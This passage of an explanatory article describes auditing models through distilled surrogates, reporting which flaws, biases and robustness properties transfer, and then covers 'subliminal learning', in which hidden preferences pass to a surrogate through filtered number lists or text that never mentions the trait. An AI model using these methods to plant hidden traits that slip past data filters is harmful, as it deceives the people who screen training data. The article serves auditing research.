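Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with spurious colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. They trained the networks on labels, but the same reasoning should apply to distillation if the original model's probabilities replace the true ones.

Suppose the original uses a complex feature that takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a simple substitute, and the substitute requires one extra bit for each input where the two differ. If they differ on 1% of the distillation data, the surrogate needs 500,000 inputs before it switches to the complex feature. If they differ on 10%, it needs 50,000. If they never differ, the surrogate won't switch however much data is used.

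Simplicity bias can mislead an auditor in two ways. The surrogate may learn a simple shortcut that the original doesn't use, as in the bird example. Or it may miss a complicated flaw in the original, such as a penalty for one combination of job, postcode and loan size, because the flaw affects so few training examples that learning it would barely reduce the surrogate's error.

The training algorithm affects the bias too. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks learned to classify digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent gave better results than Muon, a newer algorithm, when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright because it learned the digit and the pixel at once. Auditors who train several surrogates could therefore vary the algorithm as well as the random seed.

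### Small surrogates and different architectures

Even with ideal data, a surrogate can be too small to represent every feature the original uses. Suppose the surrogate of the lender's model has room for only one feature, and the data contain all four combinations of c and s equally often. The closest match by squared error is 2c, which omits the website. The surrogate still makes the same decision as the original for every applicant, so top-1 agreement is 100% even though the surrogate lacks the flaw.

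Something similar may happen in language models. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports distilling Pythia-410M, an open model, into networks of five different widths. Its theory predicts that the narrowest network must drop 25,219 of the original's features, but that these together have little effect on the loss. A rarely used feature that a flaw depends on could easily be among them. This is compatible with Stanton and colleagues' finding that a surrogate's size had little effect on fidelity, because losing rare features hardly changes average agreement.

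*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) measured agreement between surrogates and originals on data where common shortcuts fail. The models generally agreed on ordinary test data but often diverged widely on these harder inputs. Agreement was higher when the two models were similar in size, and for the smallest surrogates, a larger original lowered it. The theory in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers one possible reason. In its simplified setting, distillation fails when a good original relies on a feature that the surrogate cannot represent.

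A difference in architecture can matter even when size does not, because it changes which features are easy to learn, as the choice of units did in the linear example. Ojha and colleagues found it difficult to pass properties from transformers to convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches. In the bird experiment, the two surrogates with a different architecture from their original also did worst, though the larger gap in size may have contributed. An auditor who doesn't know the original's architecture can try surrogates with several architectures.

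### The same outputs from different hidden layers

If two models give the same outputs on every possible input, they have the same flaws in those outputs, even if they compute them differently. Internal differences matter when an auditor inspects the surrogate's hidden layers to learn which features the original detects.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that linear networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function in very different ways. Multiplying the first layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the hidden layer but not the outputs. In one demonstration, the hidden representations of a set of items form the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task. Networks that must also tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom.

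Measurements on distilled networks are mixed. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that surrogates used about 60 features per input, close to the original's 59, while models trained without the original used 71. But similar counts don't show that the features were the same. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found low alignment between the surrogate's features and the original's, even when both models had the same architecture and starting weights. Its measure compares features directly, so it would also give a low score if the surrogate held the same information in a rotated form.

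According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), if two models from a broad class that includes language models give identical probabilities on all inputs, their last hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This holds under certain conditions, including that there are more possible answers than dimensions in that layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that nearly identical probabilities are not enough, because the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their hidden layers are very different. KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so even a large difference between the two models' logits for a very unlikely answer adds little to the divergence.

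Nielsen and colleagues showed the practical effect with generated images of birds. They trained the original to recognise 33 species and attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could read the attribute from the original's last hidden layer 92% of the time. Surrogates distilled from the original's species predictions by minimising KL were right about the species 93% of the time, slightly more often than the original. But the classifier could recover the attribute from these surrogates only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. An auditor who examined only these surrogates might wrongly conclude that the original does not represent crest colour.

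Surrogates trained to match the logits were almost as accurate on species, at 92%, and the classifier recovered the attribute 72% to 75% of the time. An auditor who plans to inspect a surrogate's hidden layers should therefore train it on logits if possible. This requires the original model's scores for every answer, including very unlikely ones. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested this approach on large language models.

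## Which flaws pass from the original to the surrogate in experiments?

Matching outputs doesn't fully determine which features a surrogate uses, so researchers have to test whether a particular flaw passes on. They usually start with an original that has a known weakness or strength, distil it, and compare the surrogate with a reference model. If they measure the property as a rate, the share of it that imitation passed on is

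share passed on = (surrogate − reference model) / (original − reference model)

The share is 0 if the surrogate is no closer to the original than the reference model is, and 1 if it matches the original. The papers below don't report this share, but their figures are enough to calculate it.

### Weakness to misleading images

In 2022, Ojha and colleagues tested whether a surrogate inherits the original's weakness to misleading images. They used the original's gradients to alter 5,000 ImageNet photos slightly, so that the original would change its answer. This worked on about 85% of the photos. They then showed only those photos, all of which fool the original, to the surrogate and to a reference model with the same design as the surrogate.

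| Original → surrogate | Fooled reference model | Fooled surrogate | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 14% |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 20% |
| VGG19 → ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 11% |
| ViT → ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 0% |

These surrogates learned from the original's probabilities. Two other methods, which match hidden layers and so need access to the original's internals, gave 48.3% and 50.5% for the first pair. An auditor who could see only the probabilities would therefore have lost nothing on that pair. But most of the surrogate's failures would have happened without imitation, since the reference model failed on the same photos almost as often.

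Ojha and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the difference. The first is that distillation makes a network easier to fool in general. When they attacked the VGG11 models with photos built to fool an unrelated network, the difference almost vanished. Those photos fooled the reference model 69.0% of the time and the surrogates 70.5% to 70.7% of the time. The second is that the surrogates were closer to the original simply because they were more accurate. But photos built to fool the original still fooled surrogates more often than they fooled the reference model, even when the surrogates were no more accurate.

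### Tolerance of colour changes, and reliance on shape

Strengths can also pass to the surrogate. Ojha and colleagues trained an original on photos with randomly shifted colours, and it then gave the same answer before and after a colour shift for 92.5% of test photos. The figure was 71.3% for the reference model and 82.1% for the surrogate, although the surrogate's own training photos had normal colours. Some of the surrogate's gain came from distillation in general, because a surrogate of an ordinary original reached 74.0%. With that second surrogate as the control, 44% of the original's advantage passed on.

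This surrogate would still mislead an auditor looking for sensitivity to colour. It changes its answer on 17.9% of photos, compared with 7.5% for the original, so many of the colour failures found in the surrogate would not occur in the original.

Another experiment tested whether surrogates inherit a reliance on shape. The test images combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, and the researchers measured the share of each network's correct answers that matched the shape rather than the texture. This share was 81% for the original and 21% for the reference model. As in most of these experiments, the surrogates also learned from correct labels. The share was 26% for the surrogate trained with a low weight on the original's answers and 50% for the one trained with a high weight. The high weight also reduced accuracy on ordinary photos from 70.7% to 61.5%, close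 to the original's 60.2%, but this loss is not a drawback for an audit.

### Where inheritance failed, and where it was hard to see

Very little passed from transformers to convolutional networks. Photos built to fool a transformer fooled its surrogate no more often than they fooled the reference model, and the surrogate did not pick up the transformer's reliance on shape. In a stricter colour test, the reference model's answers stayed the same for 60.8% of photos, compared with 62.5% for a surrogate of a transformer and 75.3% for a surrogate of a convolutional network. The difference in architecture seems to be the obstacle. When both models were transformers, distillation raised their agreement on sketches from 51.4% to 56.9%.

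Inheritance can also be hard to see on ordinary inputs. Distillation raised agreement between VGG19 and ResNet18 from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary photos and from 12.8% to 31.3% on silhouettes. Ojha and colleagues point out that agreement had more room to rise on silhouettes. Even so, an auditor who compared the surrogate with a reference model only on ordinary inputs could wrongly conclude that the surrogate had learned almost nothing specific to the original.

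### Imitating a biased original

In the same paper, Ojha and colleagues tested whether a surrogate inherits racial bias in labeling the gender of faces. They trained the original on 24,000 photos, with 4,000 from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The original was less accurate on the seventh group than on the others. They distilled it using 3,850 photos, including 2,000 of people from the seventh group. A reference model trained on the same 3,850 photos was about equally accurate for every group.

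The surrogate was more accurate overall than the reference model, but its accuracy rose less for the seventh group. This made it less fair, though not necessarily less accurate for any group. The evidence is fairly weak, because the paper shows this result only in a chart and doesn't compare the surrogate with one trained to imitate a fair original. Accuracy on the seventh group might have had less room to improve, whichever original the surrogate imitated.

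### Flaws that come from the distillation data

A surrogate can also acquire a flaw that the original never had. Chormai and colleagues found surrogates that identified birds from digits pasted onto the photos. Matching the original's hidden layers can reduce the problem, but how much depends on the method. VID trains layers of the surrogate to carry as much information as possible about the original's layers, while SubDistill matches only the parts of each layer that matter for telling the birds apart. The table gives accuracy on test photos with random digits, after training on photos whose digits always matched the bird. Guessing would give 20%.

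| Original → surrogate | Outputs only | VID | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | 45.6% | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 32.0% | 28.4% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 24.0% | 28.1% | 58.3% |

VID uses hidden layers but helped clearly only with the first pair, so access to those layers was not enough by itself. When only half the training photos had digits, SubDistill stayed above 91% for all three pairs.

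To find out what the ResNet18 models were relying on, Chormai and colleagues divided each photo into 16 squares and hid one at a time. The relevance of a square is

R = (score for the whole photo) − (score with that square hidden)

For the square with the digit, they swapped in a different digit instead of hiding the square. The surrogates trained with outputs only or with VID relied mainly on the digit, while the original relied on the bird. In the worst case, the two models' relevance scores were negatively correlated, so squares with higher relevance for the surrogate tended to have lower relevance for the original. Only SubDistill gave a positive correlation.

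The maps differed because the surrogate could match the original's top answer from the digit alone, while the original had been trained on ordinary photos, where digits didn't help predict the answer.

An auditor who trusted the surrogate's map would report a flaw that the original does not have. This kind of map needs only scores, so an auditor who gets them from the original can make a map for it too, using 17 queries per photo. If the two maps differ, the auditor knows that the surrogate is using different evidence from the original.

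The risk that a surrogate inherits the flaw is probably larger in practice than the accuracy figures indicate. Chormai and colleagues used photos with random digits to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training, which favours surrogates that ignore the digits. An auditor who doesn't suspect a spurious feature can't select surrogates this way.

### Language models on new kinds of data

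In September 2026, Kannangara and Dutta asked whether surrogate language models inherit an original's ability to handle new kinds of data. They distilled models for four tasks and tested them on ordinary data and on data from other sources. The results below are for standard distillation. The first and last rows give accuracy, and the middle rows give F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much of the correct answer a model finds with how much of its answer is correct.

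| Ordinary data → new data | DeBERTa surrogate | Qwen surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs → pairs with misleading word overlap | 82.0 → 52.3 | 81.9 → 51.7 |
| Questions about Wikipedia → real search queries | 70.6 → 28.2 | 75.5 → 40.9 |
| Names in news → names in informal online text | 92.2 → 47.8 | 68.3 → 27.5 |
| Film reviews → business reviews | 92.7 → 91.4 | 93.5 → 84.7 |

Guessing would give 50% on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, so these surrogates had learned almost nothing that still worked once the shortcut failed. Kannangara and Dutta say that the gap between originals and surrogates is much larger on new data than on ordinary data. However, they publish scores only for the surrogates, so we can't tell how much of each drop comes from the original and how much from the surrogate itself.

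Another of their experiments suggests that the surrogate itself can cause a large share of its errors. They trained a DeBERTa surrogate using their full method, with weighted paraphrases. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs was 52.0% with 5,000 training examples and 68.2% with 50,000, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 83.3% to 87.4%. The original's limitations cannot explain errors that disappear when the surrogate gets more data. But the extra data also came with correct labels, so better imitation of the original may not explain all of the improvement.

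Adding paraphrases to standard distillation raised the DeBERTa surrogate's score on search queries from 28.2 to 51.9, but lowered its score on ordinary Wikipedia questions from 70.6 to 51.5. An auditor who adds paraphrases to expose shortcuts should check that the surrogate still matches the original on ordinary inputs.

### Robustness lost in distillation

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled an original that its developers had trained on misleading images to resist them. They then attacked each model separately, using that model's own gradients. With small changes to ImageNet photos, the original was still right 59.4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the surrogate and 2.0% for a reference model. None of the robustness had passed to the surrogate. On unaltered photos, the surrogate was slightly more accurate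 than the original, so testing ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the loss.

On the small photos of CIFAR-10, some robustness did pass to the surrogate, and how much depended on the strength of the attack. Under the weakest attack, the original was right 82.4% of the time, the surrogate 42.7% and the reference model 7.4%, so the surrogate kept 47% of the original's lead over the reference model. Under the strongest attack, it kept only 11%.

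Standard distillation can easily lose robustness because it matches the original's outputs at particular inputs, but not how quickly those outputs change nearby. Suppose the lender's model and its surrogate give an applicant the same score, but the surrogate's score changes steeply with income while the original's barely changes. A small edit to the income could then flip the surrogate's decision but not the original's.

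Shao and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the two models' gradients. For the ImageNet pair, this raised the surrogate's accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 37.5%. They also proved that a surrogate is at least as robust as the original if it matches the original's outputs and gradients perfectly and both models behave linearly around each input.

The method needs the original model's gradients, but an auditor who gets scores can estimate the gradients by changing one input value at a time. This takes 31 queries per applicant for a form with 30 numerical fields. A standard ImageNet photo has about 150,000 values, so it would need about 150,000 queries, far too many to be practical.

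If an image surrogate's gradients don't match the original's, a search may find many inputs that fool the surrogate but not a robust original. A medical surrogate can also lose safety behaviour that the original has.

### Larger errors on small groups

Distillation can raise average accuracy while making a model worse for some groups. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared surrogates with reference models of the same design. The table gives the change in accuracy due to distillation, in percentage points, when the original also had that design. The "long-tailed" datasets have far more photos of some classes than of others.

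| Dataset | All classes | Worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst one) |

Rarity alone does not explain the harm, because the worst class improved in the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. To look for another cause, Lukasik and colleagues took the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 and sorted its classes into ten sets by the original's accuracy. They then calculated the original's *margin* on each test photo:

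margin = (probability of the correct class) − (highest probability of any other class)

A negative margin means that the original scores a wrong answer above the correct one. The average margin was negative in five of the ten sets, and in those sets the surrogate was generally even less accurate than the original. The surrogate reproduced the original's confident mistakes and added more. An auditor searching this surrogate would have found the right weak classes but overestimated how weak the original was.

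The problem also appeared for demographic groups. On Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income, distilling random forests (models that combine many decision trees) raised accuracy by 3.10 points on average but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. These drops are relative to a model trained without distillation, so they don't show whether the original had the same problem.

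Cheng and colleagues measured a model's reliance on shortcuts as its score on ordinary data minus its score on data where the shortcuts fail. They found that surrogates often relied on shortcuts more than their originals did, even when the originals had been trained to avoid them. Better distillation data helped most, reducing the average difference between original and surrogate on this measure from 12.7 points to 8.2. Distilling in several steps, each to a slightly smaller model, reduced it to 9.9, and starting the surrogate from the original's weights reduced it to 11.5.

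Their comparison with reference models is less alarming. The difference between scores on ordinary and harder data grew mostly because distillation raised the surrogates' scores on ordinary data, while their scores on harder data stayed almost unchanged. As with the racial bias experiment, an auditor has to look at each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves that, for linear models trained by gradient descent, distillation exaggerates the training method's preference for certain solutions. This is one possible reason for enlarged errors, because if training already favours patterns that suit the majority, exaggerating that preference could make the model worse for everyone else.

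#### Compression without distillation

*Pruning* and *quantization* also make models smaller. Pruning removes some of a model's weights, and quantization stores the weights less precisely. Both start from the original's weights, so they might preserve its behaviour better than a surrogate trained from scratch.

Averages can hide changes here too. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos, and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the networks wrongly labelled men as blond about 50% more often and women about 6% more often.

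Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias, but the result depends on which errors one counts. The 50% increase in the men's rate was only from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The share of blond people that the networks missed rose from 19% to 27% for women, and from 63% to 68% for men. By that measure, compression harmed accuracy more for women, although the networks were still much worse at recognising blond men. An auditor should therefore report the actual rates for each type of error as well as any relative change.

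Hooker and colleagues also propose using disagreement between models as an audit tool. They trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned networks and listed the photos on which the two sets' most common answers differed. Under-represented groups appeared more often in this list than in the data as a whole. The unpruned networks were right on only about half of the listed photos. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the photos were difficult for both sets, because there were only two possible answers, so on each listed photo one set's most common answer had to be wrong.

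The same approach applies to language models. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) recommends checking individual test items for bias introduced by compression, because averages cannot reveal it. It also recommends repeating the test with several random seeds and levels of compression. An auditor could similarly count how many test items gain or lose a flaw when a surrogate is distilled.

### Results by type of flaw

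A flaw can also almost disappear in distillation, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with lists that stopped early. In the table below, "weakened" and "created" compare the surrogate with the original. For "enlarged", the table gives the comparison the researchers made.

| Type | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Lower accuracy for one racial group (Ojha and colleagues) | Original trained without that group; same architecture; no surrogate of a fair original as a control |
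| Inherited | Confident mistakes on some classes (Lukasik and colleagues) | Long-tailed data; same architecture; the surrogate's errors were generally larger |
| Weakened | Weakness to images built to fool the original (Ojha and colleagues) | 11% to 20% passed on between convolutional networks, and none from a transformer to a convolutional network |
| Weakened | Lists that stop early (Li and colleagues) | Almost no transfer with reverse KL and short training; clear transfer with forward KL |
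| Enlarged | Errors on the worst ImageNet classes and for some demographic groups (Lukasik and colleagues) | Compared with a reference model; the worst class improved on some other datasets |
| Enlarged | Reliance on shortcuts (Cheng and colleagues) | Compared with the original; least when the two models were similar in size |
| Created | Identifying birds from pasted digits (Chormai and colleagues) | Digits matched the birds in the distillation data; worst with a different architecture |
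| Created | Weakness to small image changes (Shao and colleagues) | Robust original; standard distillation; some robustness survived on CIFAR-10 |

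## Can a surrogate inherit a trait that its training data never mention?

In the experiments described so far, the flaw could appear in the distillation data, such as a wrong label or a list that stopped early. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a surrogate can also pick up a preference from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. This could help auditors, because they often don't know which prompts would bring out a hidden trait.

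### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B:

1. They gave one copy of the model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This copy is the original.
2. They asked the original to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
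3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, without the instructions about the animal. This copy is the surrogate.
4. They asked the surrogate for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Training on numbers from a wolf-loving original raised the share of the model's answers that named a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used a newer Qwen model and 100,000 lists, and the share of answers naming a cat as a loved animal rose from 8% to 42%.

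The effect is fragile. With Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues got it to work for several more animals by changing the training settings, but never for dolphins. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that in Cloud and colleagues' work, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code. It also warns that fine-tuning on any data can change a model's favourite tree, so a fair test needs a control surrogate trained on numbers generated by an original without the preference.

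The effect also failed when the original and the surrogate started from different base models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nothing passed on when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. Many researchers concluded that the two models must share a base, and Amjith and colleagues still state this as a requirement. Cloud and colleagues also had a proof that seemed to explain why.

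### The proof for shared starting weights

Let θ be the weights that both models start from. Training changes the original's weights by a small amount d, to θ + d, which gives it the trait. The surrogate starts at θ and learns to match the original's outputs on inputs that can be about anything.

Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs at θ. This is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The argument then takes four steps:

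1. Because d is small, the original's outputs differ from the surrogate's by about Jd.
2. The surrogate's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs. Its gradient at θ is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient. With learning rate η, the surrogate's first step is ηJᵀJd.
4. The inner product of this step with d is η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖². This is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative.

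The surrogate's step therefore never points away from the original. Unless Jd is zero, a small enough step brings the surrogate's weights closer to the original's. The argument holds for any inputs, so training on lists of numbers might be enough to pass on a trait. It also holds for soft labels, which put an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J but cannot make the product negative.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Suppose the original got its trait from one small gradient step on a loss that rewards naming owls. Then d points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and any small step with a positive inner product with d lowers it too. The surrogate therefore becomes slightly more likely to name owls, even though its training data contains only numbers.

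The lender example from earlier shows that a surrogate can inherit only part of a trait. Suppose both models start with a weight of 2 on income and 0 on the partner website, and training raises the original's website weight to 1. In the distillation data, income and website always have equal values, so every step adds equal amounts to both of the surrogate's weights. Its scores match the original's when the weights reach 2.5 on income and 0.5 on the website, so training ends with the surrogate relying on the website half as much as the original does.

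As before, an original with weights of (3, 0) would have produced the same surrogate, and the surrogate's reliance on the website would then be a surrogate-only flaw. The proof guarantees that the surrogate moves somewhat towards the original, but it can also move in other directions.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof covers one small step by the surrogate after a small change to the original, when both start from the same weights. It doesn't establish how large the effect will be or whether anyone could notice it. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, so the proof doesn't apply.

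Real training takes many steps, and J changes as it proceeds. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an original trained this way. It finds that a helpful term remains, but the drift in the weights and the original's other training examples add further terms, so the expression is no longer a pure sum of squares.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, measured how far the original can move from the starting weights it shares with the surrogate before the effect disappears. Their network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no task. They trained the original on digits, using only the first ten outputs. They then trained the surrogate, from the same starting weights, to match the original's three spare outputs on random noise alone, and tested whether it could read digits.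 A higher learning rate moves the original further from the shared start.

| Original's learning rate | Original's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the surrogate in the last row learned nothing. The spare outputs in that row still carried almost as much information about the digits (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84 at a learning rate of 0.0003), but the surrogate could no longer use it. A long distance from the start may also explain why a shared start did not raise test agreement in Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

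### How numbers can carry a preference

The proof leaves open what changes in the numbers when a language model loves owls, and what the surrogate learns from them.

An early idea was that some tokens are entangled. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, found that making a model more likely to produce "owl" also makes it more likely to produce "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues later showed that surrogates still pick up the preference when the training data exclude entangled tokens. They instead proposed *divergence tokens*, the positions where originals with different preferences would pick different next tokens. If a cat-loving and an owl-loving original would write the same list except for one digit, only that digit can teach the surrogate which animal to prefer.

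*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested this with a different trait, a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias transferred in seven of eight models, by under 0.2 to roughly 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the divergence tokens out of the training loss cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, and the remaining shift was within noise.

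Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data. *Steering-vector distillation* is a theory of what the surrogate learns from it. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour towards some trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated one for each animal:

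v = (average activations with the animal prompt) − (average activations with a neutral prompt)

Removing the vector v from the original model's activations as it wrote the numbers kept almost all of the preference from passing to the surrogate. Adding v to the activations in place of the prompt still passed the preference on. Fine-tuning gave the surrogate a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the preference.

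This theory also predicts which traits a surrogate will inherit. Across 16 animals, the better v worked as a steering vector on the untrained model, the more the surrogate came to prefer that animal (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals v had no effect, and the surrogate inherited none of those preferences. Blank and colleagues think that transfer fails between different models because each represents an animal by a different vector. Steering the open model OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote when it had the same trait.

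Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked why a preference changes the numbers the original model writes. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or the change might come from accidental, meaningless connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as the base for both original and surrogate. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the preference passed on 1.9 times as strongly as without it in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. This supports the explanation based on accidental connections, though they don't claim to have ruled out other routes.

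These accounts are mostly compatible. Accidental connections could change a few divergence tokens, and the surrogate could learn a steering vector from those tokens. But Hadley and Gultepe found that a surrogate imitated a steering vector only if they had used one to create the original, not if they had prompted the original. Blank and colleagues mainly studied prompted originals. The disagreement may come partly from how each group made its vector. Blank and colleagues compared the surrogate with a vector from the animal-loving prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used one from requests such as "Tell me about cats". That difference can't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted original's numbers, so the conflict remains.

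### Training settings

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

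Both results seem to depend on the settings. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and used up to a million examples. The preference then transferred at every rank and with full fine-tuning. New examples helped more than repetition. Training for 40 passes through 10,000 examples never matched two passes through 25,800. That fits the divergence-token theory, since repeating the data adds no new divergence tokens.

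The studies also disagree about Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama surrogates named the target animal in almost 100% of answers. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and searched for good settings, which may explain the difference. If an auditor's surrogate shows no hidden trait, the original model may still have one, because the auditor may have trained the surrogate badly.

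### Different base models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested which properties shared by the original and the surrogate matter. They used Pythia, a family of small open research models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They fine-tuned originals to prefer an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained thousands of surrogates on the filtered lists. They trained control surrogates on numbers from models without the preference.

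The table shows how many surrogates gave the target animal a higher probability than *every* control did. The gains are for those surrogates only, measured in percentage points over a matched control.

| Original and surrogate | Beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
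| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is well above chance. With different starting weights and data order, for example, 5,010 surrogates beat every control, whereas chance alone would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. Preferences also passed between OLMo models with different starting weights and training texts. Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a base.

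A shared start still helps a great deal in Pythia, where the typical gain is tiny without it. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the surrogates' general language ability. In OLMo the advantage was smaller, with a median gain of 9.6 points with the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points with different models. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* found no clear advantage for a shared start among five larger Pythia models, although it used preferences between pairs of answers instead of numbers. Most of the transfer came from two of the five models, and most of it also went to those two.

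The GPT-4o result is consistent with these findings. If only about one surrogate in six beats the controls, and usually by a point or two, a few runs with one pair of models will probably show no effect. Tang and colleagues refute only the conclusion that others drew from such failures.

The results differ from earlier findings about what carries the signal. In one test, the researchers replaced every number in the lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the original model had put each number first in its answers. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The signal may take different forms in different models.

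#### Broader prompts

Transfer between model families is much stronger when the original model writes ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues told Gemma-3 to favour Catholicism and to answer general requests briefly, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to Catholicism. They trained GPT-4.1 on a random 90% of the remaining answers. When asked about its favourites, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers, while controls almost never named it or a related religion.

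The effect depended on how open-ended the prompts were. A Gemma-3 surrogate named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on answers to 5,000 very open-ended requests, such as to tell a story, but less than 20% of the time when the 5,000 requests were only moderately open-ended. Much of the effect on GPT-4.1 also remained after another model reworded every answer, with the share falling only to 44%. This suggests that the signal is in the tone or framing of the text, which different models interpret in similar ways, so text that never mentions the trait may still hint at it.

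#### Soft labels

Tang and colleagues also trained surrogates on soft labels, which are the original's probabilities for every next token. The surrogates continued ordinary passages, and the researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal the original preferred. A preference for bears passed from the original to the surrogate in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Here the training data do mention the trait, because the original's probabilities cover every possible token, including "bear". The original ranked tokens related to its animal among its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. When Tang and colleagues used only the top ten tokens and left out 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared.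 An auditor who gets soft labels can therefore look for unexpected tokens in them before training anything.

### Noticing the trait

A hidden trait is most likely to reach the surrogate if both models share a base. Suppose a lender fine-tuned an open model to build its customer chatbot. If an auditor knows which model the lender used, the auditor should start the surrogate from the same one. If the base is unknown or closed, open-ended prompts are a better choice than number lists or arithmetic.

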